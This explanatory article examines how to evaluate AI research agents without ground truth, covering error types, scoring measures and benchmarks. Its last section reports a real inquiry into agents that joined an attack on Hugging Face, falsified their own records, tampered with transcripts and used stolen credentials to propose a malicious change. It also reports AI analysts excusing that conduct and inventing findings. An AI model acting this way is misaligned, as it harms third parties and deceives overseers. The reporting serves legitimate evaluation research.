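# The reliability of AI research agents in open-ended investigations without ground truth

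## What it means to investigate without an answer key

An AI research agent is a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that searches the web or a large collection of documents, reads what it finds, decides what to look for next, and then writes a report with sources. Several companies sell one, usually under the name "deep research". OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a run that begins with a plan the user can edit and ends with a structured report whose citations let the user check it. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* recommends Google's version for market analysis and due diligence (the background checks before a business deal) and gives a two-hour limit for a single run.

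Some of this work concerns real people. Reporters use agents to examine released government files, and researchers have built agents that look for bad news about a bank's customers. According to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system*, requests to research or verify information about people, places and organisations make up about 5% of its agent's use. For many such requests, nobody knows the correct answer before or after the agent runs. Without an independently known correct answer, which researchers call *ground truth*, reliability is hard to measure because a fluent report with forty citations looks much the same whether its conclusion is true or false.

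### The working loop

In an invented case, a resident of a small town asks an agent whether a councillor steered a £400,000 road-repair contract to a relative's firm. The councillor's brother, Peter Lowe, at some point held shares in the local paving company that won the contract. The council puts its minutes online, a public register lists company directors and shareholders, and the local newspaper covered the award.

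The agent first splits the request into smaller questions: who owned the company, who decided on the award, what part the councillor played, and whether a rival bid was cheaper. It searches for each, reads the pages that look promising, and follows up on what it finds. The register shows that Lowe left the company's board eighteen months before the award, so the agent also looks into what happened to his shares, which was not in its plan. It keeps searching and reading until it has enough or runs out of time, then writes its report.

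*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalises this loop. Before step *t*, the agent has a research state *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, which contains its current plan, evidence and notes. Based on that state, it picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), and the output goes into a new state *s*<sub>*t*</sub>. The agent writes the report from the last state. If it misreads the register at step 3, the error is therefore still in its notes at step 30 unless it has reread the register by then.

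Each action depends on what came before, so nobody can list the steps in advance. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, Chen and Bao (2026) distinguish such agents from "workflows", which gather evidence along a fixed outline, and note that two independent runs on the same question may produce reports that differ considerably in structure and content. One good report about the councillor is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good.

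Many products also divide the work among several agents. In the system Anthropic describes, a lead agent draws up the plan and sends out subagents, each with its own search task. The lead agent writes the report from their findings, and a separate citation agent then decides where the citations belong. So one agent may read the council's minutes, another write the sentence about them, and a third attach the footnote. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can get corrupted along the way.

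### When nobody has the answer

Some research questions are hard but closed, meaning that they have one correct answer and the people who set them know it. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, for example, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask agents to name a footballer's father, but mask the direct routes to the answer so that the agent has to find it through a brother and a stepmother.

The question about the councillor is less fixed. "Steered" could mean that she voted for the award, that she helped write a specification only one company could meet, or that she mentioned her brother to an official at the right moment. The agent has to choose one or more of these meanings, and what it reads along the way will influence the choice. *FieldGuide* (Hagar, 2026), a study of agents for journalists' document work, treats this as normal in reporting, where the reporter starts with a broad need and arrives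 at the precise question through rounds of searching, reading and comparing. Two competent people may therefore reach different results. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that two experts given the same query will write distinct reports of potentially equal quality, so an evaluator who marked everything against a single reference report would penalise some good work for being different.

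Evidence is also missing, and some kinds are more likely to be missing than others. Councils announce contract awards but rarely publish the sheets on which officials scored the bids. If the agent finds no declaration of interest from the councillor, it can't tell from that alone whether she never made one or the clerk never uploaded it.

Some facts never come out. If the councillor spoke privately to the official in a car park and neither of them ever talks about it, no amount of searching will settle the matter, and the investigation should end by saying plainly that the evidence does not settle the question. The unsolved biomedical problems in the *OpenBioRQ* (2026) test set are different, because a future trial might solve them.

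Parts of such a report can be checked. The date of the award, the price and the company's ownership on that day are all on record somewhere. An open-ended investigation consists largely of small closed questions like these. The missing answer key is mostly for the step from their answers to the conclusion, so an evaluator can confirm every date in the report and still not know whether the councillor steered the award.

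### Five kinds of error

Suppose the report concludes that she did. It could have gone wrong in at least five ways, which call for different checks.

An agent's report may rely on an invented source. For example, it might cite a headline and date for an article that the local newspaper never published. A reader can catch this by looking for the article, although a dead link alone proves little because real pages disappear too.

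A citation can also point to a real source that does not support the claim, where *support* means that the source contains what the claim asserts. The report cites the minutes of 4 May for the statement that the councillor voted for the award, but the minutes contain only the decision and a list of those present. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of unfaithful citation from a citation to a source that does not exist. An unsupported claim can still be true. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) mentions a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers about other catalysts or starting materials.

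Conversely, a claim can be false even when its source fully supports it. Suppose the newspaper reported in May that Lowe owned the paving company because its reporter had used an old copy of the register. Lowe had sold his shares a year earlier, but the agent repeats the report accurately and cites it properly. Ben Avraham and colleagues call it a fallacy to treat this alignment between claim and citation as correctness. The claim also needs *corroboration*, which is confirmation by a source that does not depend on the first one. The agent could check the current share register, since websites that copied the newspaper's story would add no independent evidence.

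An agent can also confuse two people who share a name. Another Peter Lowe, in another county, has a conviction for rigging bids, and the agent attributes it to the councillor's brother. This error is hard to catch because every source is genuine, every quotation is exact, and the conviction did happen, but to somebody else. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches for bad news about bank customers. It notes that a common name may match thousands of people, and it makes identity a separate item in the agent's questionnaire. As the item is worded, however, the model rates its confidence that a document describes a person *named* so-and-so, so an article about either Peter Lowe would pass. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles the public writings of a named expert, is stricter. It checks whether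 the name is ambiguous before it collects anything, and if so it makes the user choose. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studies cases where the agent has no chance to notice the ambiguity because the lookup hides a second matching record.

The last type of error is omission. The minutes of the April meeting record that the councillor declared her brother had been involved with one of the bidders, and that she left the room. The agent either never opened the minutes or opened them and left this out. Every sentence in the report may be true, but the report still misleads. Omissions are harder to catch than the other errors because the report contains no statement to check, so the reader has to know the records independently.

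These errors also differ in severity. In an audit codebook, Hagar grades a wrong peripheral detail as minor and a made-up event or person as severe. Omitting a requested detail is minor, omitting documents that complicate a claim is moderate, and omitting documents that contradict it is severe. In investigations of people, it also matters whether a statement is a *damaging claim*, one that would harm an identifiable person's reputation, safety or livelihood if others believed it. If an agent wrongly reports that Peter Lowe has a conviction, for example, he may lose his job. A careful user therefore treats a damaging claim from an agent as a *lead*, a possible finding that somebody still has to verify before anyone relies on it.

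### Precision, recall, abstention and calibration

A hypothetical examiner who knows everything about the affair breaks it down into 100 possible findings, small facts that the records could establish, such as who held the company's shares on the day of the award. The agent reports on 60 of them and gets 54 right.

*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are correct, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. *Recall* is the share of the things there were to find that the agent found, here 54 out of 100, or 54%. Recall is usually called *coverage* when the list of things to find comes from a human team's report. Either figure is easy to raise on its own. An agent that reports only one certain fact has 100% precision but 1% recall, while an agent that reports every rumour may have high recall but make many false claims.

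That leaves 40 possible findings. If the agent says for each one that the evidence does not settle it, it *abstains*, and its abstention rate is 40%. If it had left them out instead, its precision and recall would be the same, but the reader would not know which questions were still open. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore argues for publishing the abstention rate next to accuracy. It distinguishes abstention from a safety refusal, where a model declines a dangerous request whatever it knows. *AgentAbstain* (2026) extends the idea from answers to actions and deliverables, so an agent should also hold back when the report it was asked for would be "epistemically unjustified", meaning that the evidence would not support it.

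Abstaining can be right or wrong, and Song and colleagues score it with separate precision and recall. Suppose an agent lacked the deciding evidence in 35 of 100 cases, abstained in 30 of them and guessed in the other 5. Its recall for abstention is 30 out of 35, or about 86%. Suppose it also abstained in 10 cases where it had the evidence. Only 30 of its 40 abstentions were then justified, a precision of 75%.

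*Calibration* is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose an agent gave 95% confidence to 40 findings, all of them correct, and 85% to another 20, of which 14 were correct. Its average confidence of about 92% is close to its overall accuracy of 90%, even though it was 5 points too cautious on the 40 and 15 points too sure on the 20. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here it is (40 × 5 + 20 × 15) / 60, or about 8.3 percentage points. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) computes it over ten bands of confidence.

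None of these measures accounts for the harm that a correct finding can do. Suppose an anonymous blog was the first to raise concerns about the contract, and the agent works out from its style and a few stray details that the writer is a junior clerk at the council. This is *deanonymization*, linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account or text to a real person. It would count as a success for both precision and recall, but it might end the clerk's career. The clerk had relied on *practical obscurity*, the privacy people have because scattered public facts are hard to find and combine, and a research agent makes that work easy.

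### Stand-ins for truth

Measuring precision requires knowing which of an agent's findings are right, and measuring recall requires a complete list of what it should have found. In a real investigation, nobody knows all of this. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) says that direct calibration of research reports is also difficult because there is no ground truth. One alternative is to score how the agent worked instead of whether its conclusions are true. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) does this by using an agent's logs to score how it handled evidence, without a reference answer. But an agent can handle evidence carefully and still reach a false conclusion, or handle it carelessly and guess right.

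Most evaluations put something else in the place of the missing answer:

- With planted answers, the people who set the test hide a known fact in a controlled set of documents, as Song and colleagues do in a closed copy of Wikipedia, and see whether the agent gets to it.
- Experts can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually weighted, against which a person or an *AI judge* (a language model used to mark another model's output) then marks the report.
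- A human team's report on the same matter can serve as the yardstick, or the team itself can do the marking, as in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), where the authors of unpublished papers reviewed what agents made of their research questions.
- The cited sources allow a check of support, which exposes invented and misused sources but lets through a faithful copy of somebody else's mistake.
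- Professional verification means that people who answer for the result check it before they use it, which is how reporters at The New York Times are meant to treat the agent that Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026), in *Epstein Files Engine*, describe.
- The person described knows things about their own life that no stranger can look up, though a councillor accused of favouring her brother would have reason to deny a true charge as firmly as a false one.

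## Benchmarks that mark research reports with rubrics and AI judges

Comparing research agents fairly requires reading many long reports. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine commercial systems on 100 tasks, which produced 900 reports, and those from Google's agent averaged more than 50,000 characters. Few teams can pay experts to read that much, so an AI judge usually marks the reports. The benchmarks differ mainly in what they give the judge to mark against: another report, a rubric, the cited pages or a search engine.

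### DeepResearch Bench and its two scores

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) set agents 100 research tasks from 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. To find out what people want researched, they collected 96,147 queries that users had sent to a chatbot with web search, and had a language model pick out the 44,019 that needed real research. They based the mix of tasks on the fields of those queries, and experienced specialists then wrote the tasks. FutureSearch has a benchmark with almost the same name, but its tasks have known answers and, as Epoch AI explains, its agents search a stored snapshot of the web.

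Du and colleagues' first score, RACE, rates the quality of a report in four steps:

1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides how much each of four qualities should count for the task: comprehensiveness, depth, following the instructions, and readability. It does this several times, and the final weights are the averages.
2. For each quality, the judge writes a set of weighted criteria that fit the task.
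3. The judge reads the agent's report next to a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
4. The weighted scores add up to a total for the agent's report, *S*<sub>agent</sub>, and one for the reference, *S*<sub>ref</sub>. The final score is *S*<sub>agent</sub> / (*S*<sub>agent</sub> + *S*<sub>ref</sub>), usually multiplied by 100.

If the agent's report gets 7.2 and the reference gets 8.0, the score is 7.2 / 15.2, or about 47 out of 100. *Web$hell* (2026) notes that a score of 50 means the two reports were rated equally. A report with twice the reference's total would get 67. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges given one report at a time tended to give everything high marks.

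Google's Gemini agent wrote the reference reports in April 2025. RACE therefore measures how a report compares with Gemini's. None of the four steps involves looking anything up.

The second score, FACT, checks the report's citations. A language model extracts each statement that has a link and pairs it with that link, keeping only one pair when several statements give the same fact and cite the same link. Statements without a link are not counted. Software then downloads the text of each linked page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement. *Citation accuracy* is the share of pairs that pass, and *effective citations* are the average number of passing pairs per report. In the road-contract case, FACT would catch the vote that the minutes don't record, but pass the newspaper's outdated claim about who owned the paving company.

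The four specialised agents that Du and colleagues tested in 2025 scored as follows:

| Agent | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 81.44% | 111.21 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 77.96% | 40.79 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 90.24% | 31.26 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 83.59% | 8.15 |

The two agents whose reports scored highest on RACE had the lowest citation accuracy. Gemini's figures work out to about 137 cited statements per report, roughly 25 of them unsupported. Perplexity's work out to about 35, with 3 or 4 unsupported. A reader who wants broad coverage might still prefer Gemini, but would have many more citations to check.

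Scores have gone up since. In April 2026 the top entry on DeepResearch Bench's own leaderboard, an agent called Xiaoyi DeepResearch, had 57.00, meaning the judge scored it about a third higher than the reference. The leaderboard has since moved to a newer judge, GPT-5.5. In a snapshot from 14 September 2026, reproduced in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), SPIA DeepResearch had 55.12 and OpenAI's agent 47.84. On a successor test, DeepResearch Bench II, the same report lists 51.35 for its developers' own agent, 48.18 for Claude's and 47.16 for ChatGPT's. Many published comparisons use older scores than their publication dates suggest. *Dr.Credit* (September 2026) and *DRBench Pro* (November 2026), for example, still list the 2025 RACE scores of the OpenAI, Google and Perplexity agents.

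### What agreement with experts measures

Du and colleagues compared RACE's judgments with those of human experts. They took reports from four agents on 50 of the Chinese tasks and had three experts score the reports on each task. When comparing two reports on the same task, RACE preferred the same one as the experts in 71.33% of cases. The experts agreed with one another in 68.44%, and a judge given a simple prompt instead of the RACE procedure agreed with the experts in 58.89%.

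RACE predicts an expert's preference about as well as another expert does, but this is a low bar because two experts disagree on almost a third of pairs. Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between RACE and the experts, but this compares the average scores of only four agents. Within single tasks the correlation was about 0.60, even after they dropped 13 tasks on which the experts' scores were too inconsistent. RACE is much better at ranking agents over many tasks than at telling whether a particular report is good, which is what someone who has just received a report about a councillor needs to know.

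A more basic problem with using this agreement as evidence of reliability is that the experts and the judge scored the same four qualities, which do not include factual accuracy. If a fluent but false report impresses both, it counts as agreement.

Gemini also wrote this benchmark's reference reports, judged the results and came first. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that such a set-up is circular. Wang and colleagues, who also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, tested for favouritism by having GPT-5 mark the same reports. Seven of their nine systems kept their rank, the other two, which were adjacent, swapped places, and Gemini's agent still came first. However, its score fell from 8.51 out of 10 to 5.29. Rankings seem to hold up fairly well when the judge changes, but a score means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

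*DRACO* (2026) is a rubric benchmark that Perplexity built from its own users' requests, and Perplexity's agent came first in the original comparison. Developers have since published their own results. In June 2026, a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev listed an Anthropic model first with 86.4%, followed by Claude Mythos Preview with 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 80.4%. Anthropic ran the tests for the latter two itself, using its own Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, whereas a Gemini model judged Perplexity's original result. The improvement between successive Claude models under one judge is probably real, but the gap between Anthropic's and Perplexity's figures is harder to interpret.

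### Expert-written criteria

Sharma and colleagues use an AI judge, but people write all the criteria it applies. Their benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per prompt, and took more than 2,800 hours of work. One person drafts a prompt and its criteria, a second revises them with the first until both are satisfied, and a third makes the final changes. The "expert" writers have a strong technical background and know the topic, but they are not necessarily specialists in it.

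Each criterion has a weight between −5 and +5. For a question about whether social media has been good for society, a report earns +5 for covering at least five areas of life, and −4 for sweeping statements about mental health without citations. The judge decides whether the report meets each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). With *w*<sub>i</sub> for the weight of criterion *i* and *m*<sub>i</sub> for the judge's verdict, the score is

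*S* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>i</sub> / (sum of the positive weights).

Negative criteria can lower the score but do not change the maximum.

Gemini's agent scored highest, at 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's at 66.4% and Perplexity's at 56.6%. The agents were good at finding facts that the prompt explicitly asked for. Sharma and colleagues attribute nearly half of the agents' failures to leaving out what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, or to listing findings without connecting them.

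Nine annotators marked the same 303 reports, so the judge's verdicts could be compared with theirs criterion by criterion. Agreement was measured with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible verdict and averages the results, up to a maximum of 1. It was between 0.72 and 0.76 when the only verdicts were "met" and "not met", but fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partly" was added. The 67.7% above comes from the less reliable three-verdict marking. With two verdicts, the same agent gets 61.5%.

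The wording of the criteria also had a large effect. Short examples inside a criterion raised agreement by a few points, but when a language model rewrote the criteria in more detail, agreement on Gemini's reports fell from 0.76 to 0.56. This is some reason to worry about RACE, where a model writes all the criteria, although writing a new criterion is a different task from rewriting a person's.

### How a false accusation scores 95%

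A rubric score adds up many small judgments, so it can hide one large mistake. Suppose a council engineer wrote the specification for a road contract so that only one firm could meet it. The people who write the rubric know this and list 20 equally weighted criteria. The first 19 cover matters such as the date of the award, the price, the rival bids and the ownership of the paving company, and the last is whether the report identifies the engineer. An agent that gets the first 19 right but blames a councillor who had nothing to do with the specification scores 95%.

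Negative criteria can have little effect on the score. If each of the 20 criteria is worth 5 points, the report misses only the one for identifying the engineer and gets 95%. Subtracting 5 points for accusing an innocent person, the largest penalty in Sharma and colleagues' scheme, still leaves it with 90%. Unequal weights lower the score more. If identifying the engineer is worth 5 points and every other criterion 1, the report gets 19 of 24 points, or 79%, and the same penalty reduces that to 14 of 24, or 58%. A stricter rule would fail any report that makes a false damaging claim, whatever else it gets right.

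But all of these repairs depend on knowing that the engineer did it. In an investigation without ground truth, the people who write the rubric don't know who did it, so they can only require the report to say who was responsible and explain the evidence. A well-argued report that blames the councillor also meets that criterion, and its score rises to 100%.

Rubric authors can at least reward an agent for stopping its search. *Web$hell* describes DeepWeb-Bench, a test in which agents fill in a grid of figures about eight entities, and the rubric specifies which cells should be answered as unavailable. This works when the rubric authors have established that a figure can't be found. It is much harder to establish in advance whether anyone could find out what the councillor said in a car park.

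### Judges that search for themselves

The judges in RACE and FACT have less information than the agents they mark. An agent may have read a hundred pages, while its RACE judge has two reports and its FACT judge has only the pages that the agent chose to cite. Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that this produces a "Mirage of Synthesis", in which fluent prose and matching citations make a report look sound even though its facts or reasoning are faulty. Their remedy, DREAM, gives the judge roughly the same tools as the agent.

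In DREAM, an agent with web search first researches the question and turns the essential facts into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For a report on the forced sale of TikTok's American business, one RACE criterion is whether the report provides the deadline and explains how it could be extended. A question on DREAM's checklist is whether the report gives the current deadline as 23 January 2026. A report with an outdated deadline could satisfy the RACE criterion but would fail DREAM's question.

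The same agent also writes harder questions about the report's reasoning, each with a plan for checking the answer against outside evidence. A separate procedure takes the 30 most important factual claims in the report and searches for each in neutral terms. To check a claim that inflation dropped to 2%, it would look up the current inflation rate, because a search for the claim itself would mostly bring up pages that repeat it. It then collects passages that support or contradict each claim, and the judge weighs them.

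Ben Avraham and colleagues tested DREAM against RACE and FACT by damaging reports on purpose in three ways.

The first test used out-of-date reports. For each of 20 fast-moving questions, an agent wrote one report with current information from December 2025, one with nothing later than January 2025, and one with nothing later than January 2024. The average RACE score for comprehensiveness was 50.02 for the current reports, 50.04 for those limited to January 2025, and 44.81 for those limited to January 2024, so being almost a year out of date did not lower the score. DREAM's checklist score fell from 79.35 to 44.80 to 22.34. On a question about the current pope, RACE's comprehensiveness score rose from 48.29 to 55.75 as the reports got older, although both older reports used only information from before Leo XIV's election. DREAM gave those two reports zero.

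The second test compared a sound report with a faulty one on each of ten questions, both produced from the same source material. The faulty reports contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences and cherry-picked evidence, but read just as smoothly. They scored about 9% lower on RACE on average, and several beat the sound ones. Their scores on DREAM's reasoning measure were about 40% lower.

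The third test used false claims backed by citations that support them. Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and found a real web page to support each claim. One false claim, that 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, came from a 2019 study, while newer data put the share below 1%. They then gradually replaced the true claims with false ones. FACT's citation accuracy stayed at about 100%, even when all 15 claims were false. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the number of false claims.

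FACT worked as designed in that last test, since every page did support its claim. But all three tests are small, and the people who chose the faults also designed the detector. The false claims were also unusually easy to refute. They included claims that the Earth is flat, that the moon landing was staged and that cracking one's knuckles is dangerous, all of which many pages debunk. If the question were who owned a local paving company in May, a searching judge might find only one newspaper article, and that article could be wrong.

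When Ben Avraham and colleagues ran DREAM on three open-source agents, LangChain's agent scored highest for citing its claims and citing them correctly, with 15.92 out of 100, but lowest for factuality, with 44.64. The Smolagents agent had the highest factuality score, 58.15, but it almost never tied a claim to a source and scored 4.78 for citations, so its more accurate reports would have been harder for a reader to check.

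Wang and colleagues also let the judge search, and they applied it to commercial products. Their fact-checker splits a report into sections and pulls out every statement about a number, date, event, place or person, whether or not it has a citation. It then searches the web and labels each statement Right, Wrong or Unknown. Manus, a general-purpose agent, had the largest share of Right statements, 82.3%, but ranked eighth of nine for report quality. Claude's agent ranked second for quality but second from last for its share of Right statements, 60.7%. Even Manus's reports averaged 2.2 statements labelled Wrong, and those from Perplexity's agent averaged 9.1. Wang and colleagues collected the reports between August and November 2025, and the companies have since replaced the underlying models.

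Most of the statements not marked Right were marked Unknown, and scores depend heavily on how a benchmark counts these. Wang and colleagues divide the Right statements by all statements, which gives Perplexity's agent 58.9%. DREAM leaves unverifiable claims out of the calculation, which would give the same agent about 80%. Wang and colleagues' stricter method seems better for investigations of people, because an accusation that nobody can confirm may do as much harm as a false one.

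The fact-checker also makes mistakes. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and it agreed with them on 73%, counting Wrong and Unknown as the same answer. Wang and colleagues then had an expert, with help from GPT-5.2, re-examine 20 of the statements on which they disagreed. The expert judged the checker right in 14 cases and the original experts right in 6. The checker had often searched more thoroughly than they had. The 73% therefore probably understates the checker's accuracy, though a review by one person assisted by another AI model is weak evidence. The review also shows that a quick human check can be an unreliable standard.

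### Planted evidence

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRAGE, a set of 750 tasks with planted answers, in which the visible evidence is often misleading. The agent reviews suspicious edits to Wikipedia in 300 tasks, handles refunds and possible fraud for an online shop in another 300, and moderates a copy of Reddit in the remaining 150.

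In each task, the agent starts with a short notice, such as one saying that a customer wants $176.10 back for an order he says never arrived. The decisive evidence is on other pages, such as the order history, a security log or a user's earlier posts. The designers also added pages that look relevant but don't help determine the answer. To establish the correct answer, they wrote rules, including a handbook for the imaginary shop, and applied them to the hidden facts. A second annotator then checked each task.

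The designers can mark the agent's investigation, reasoning and decision separately because they know which pages matter and the software logs which pages the agent opens. The investigation score is the share of required pages that the agent visited. A judge marks the reasoning by comparing the agent's explanation with the planted facts. The decision earns 1 point if it is right, 0.8 if it is an acceptable alternative such as passing the case to a person, and 0 if it is wrong.

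Sakib and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a sample of 115 tasks. Average decision scores were 64.9% on Reddit, 53.9% on Wikipedia and 41.2% in the shop. They also describe three patterns of failure.

The first is that agents reach the right area of a site but miss the evidence there. On Reddit they visited 48.7% of the required pages on average, but their explanations scored only 26.2%. On Wikipedia they hardly investigated. Their investigation scores of around 30% came mostly from the page that opened automatically, which counted as one of the three or four required pages.

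The second pattern, "Collapse under Contradiction", appeared when Sakib and colleagues gave the agents hints about where to look. Investigation scores rose in all three settings, and decision scores rose by 11.4 points in the shop and 7.9 on Reddit. On Wikipedia the average decision score did not improve, and five of the eight models did worse. A likely explanation, which they have not tested directly, is that these tasks require the agent to give up a coherent and plausible story when something on another page contradicts it. The average decision score was lowest, at 10.2%, in cases where several accounts were secretly working together.

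Third, agents cited evidence they had never seen. Sakib and colleagues compared the names, numbers and links in each explanation with the pages the agent had opened, and found invented facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs. Eight models on 115 tasks make only 920 runs, so the 2,424 must include runs with hints. Without hints, the averages were between 18% and 23%, depending on the setting. The check matches text, so it may sometimes mistake a paraphrase for an invention.

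The agents' decisions were usually better than their explanations. In one group of Reddit tasks, which required reading through a user's history, decisions scored 70.8% and explanations 5.0%. An evaluator who checked only the decisions would have thought these agents fairly competent. Agents also often reversed correct decisions when a guilty user sent a plausible but false appeal. The GPT model reversed 60% of them and the Gemini model 52%. When the agents had been wrong and someone sent real evidence, they almost never completed the correction.

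When designers plant the truth, they can mark the step from the evidence to the conclusion, which a rubric for an open question leaves unmarked. An agent that blames the wrong person gets no points for the decision, no matter how many dates it gets right. The designers can also tell whether it failed because it never opened the page with the evidence, overlooked it or drew the wrong conclusion. But an AI judge still has to mark the reasoning. When Sakib and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with GPT-5.1 as the judge, the two judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.92 on Reddit but only 0.68 on Wikipedia and 0.62 in the shop, and these were the better results of two attempts.

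Having certain answers makes MIRAGE less realistic. Sakib and colleagues chose only cases that have a clear answer once all the facts are known, so decisive evidence always exists and the agent can always reach it. In the road-contract case, there may be no such evidence. An agent is right to assume that a MIRAGE case has a hidden truth to uncover, but in a real investigation the same assumption could lead it to find a scandal where there was none. The agents also worked without images, had at most 25 steps, and chose from a short list of verdicts, whereas a real investigator would have to write a report. MessageBoardAuditBench uses a real case and judges agents against a human team's inquiry, so the right answer is less certain than in MIRAGE.

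### Repeat runs and contradictions

An evaluator can check an agent's work without a reference report, rubric or planted answer by giving it the same question several times and comparing its conclusions. If Peter Lowe sells his shares before the award in one report and sells the same shares after it in another, at least one report is wrong, and the evaluator can tell this without knowing when he sold them. The same test works between two agents, or between two pages of one report.

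Reports have to be compared claim by claim, because scores can hide a contradiction. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, every agent does each task three times, and the results give the average score and its spread, which helps in judging whether one agent is really better than another. But two reports could both score 70% and accuse different people. The evaluator also has to check that the claims conflict, since "Lowe owned shares in March" and "Lowe owned no shares in May" can both be true.

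Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than contradiction. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, such as whether Lowe held shares on the day of the award. If the errors in three runs are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. When the runs agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore 0.8 / 52, or about 1.5%. Now suppose the 20% is the chance that the top search result is an outdated newspaper story, and every run relies on it. The runs then always agree, and the chance that they are wrong is still 20%, however many runs are added.

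The false claims in Ben Avraham and colleagues' citation test show how this could happen, since each cited a real page that any number of runs could find and quote correctly. Repeating an AI judge's scoring has the same weakness, because it exposes random error but not a bias that all the repetitions share. Wang and colleagues had Gemini score the quality of their reports three times, and the scores barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.08 on a ten-point scale. GPT-5 scored the same reports 2.4 to 3.2 points lower.

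Repeat runs are therefore more useful when they can't all make the same mistake. An evaluator could use models from different companies, or different search engines, but these may still lead to the same newspaper story. It would be better to keep one run away from the newspaper and start it from the share register, so that any agreement with the other runs would corroborate the finding.

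## Testing agents against a human team's investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a real inquiry in which AI agents did most of the reading, whereas most benchmarks use questions written for the purpose. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had to establish what these agents had done and why, without an answer key.

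Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the length of the transcripts to 10,000 novels.

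Three people can't read that much in six days, so they gave most of it to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysts often directed agents of their own. The researchers estimate that the work used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied.

### How the AI analysts went wrong

The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. Greenblatt, who did most of the work on the transcripts, later half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI output that was often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand.

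Some of the errors were omissions. An analyst preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. An early search of the transcripts for deception missed agents that had falsified parts of their own records. The researchers found examples while following up on that search, so they searched specifically for falsified records and found 96 transcripts. They treat that number as a minimum because the new search also missed cases they already knew about.

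Other errors were inventions. One analyst reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers asked another to look through everything for interesting events. It made many claims that did not hold up, but it also found some real conflicts between agents.

Some results depended on definitions. Under strict criteria, at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In earlier searches, which used looser criteria and also counted some related kinds of tampering, the share was around 50%. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but each would give a very different impression if reported alone.

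The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up did not clearly say that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board". This was the message board where the agents were planning the attack, so the approval came from other agents involved in it.

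An error like this is hard to catch by checking facts, because the agent did have the board's approval. The same thing could plausibly happen if an agent investigating a company mostly read the company's own emails.

GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the analysts were partly investigating copies of themselves. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any analyst lying, but they are not confident they would have.

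They checked what they could by hand, and for some narrow questions they also had a proper test. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so an analyst wrote software to estimate it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The researchers hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared each with the software's estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. They had no comparable test for whether a summary described an agent's motives fairly.

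Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Both judgments come from people who used the analysts intensively, but the inquiry did not measure how many of the analysts' findings were right or how many important facts they missed. Measuring this requires a finished human investigation and agents that start from the same evidence.

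### MessageBoardAuditBench

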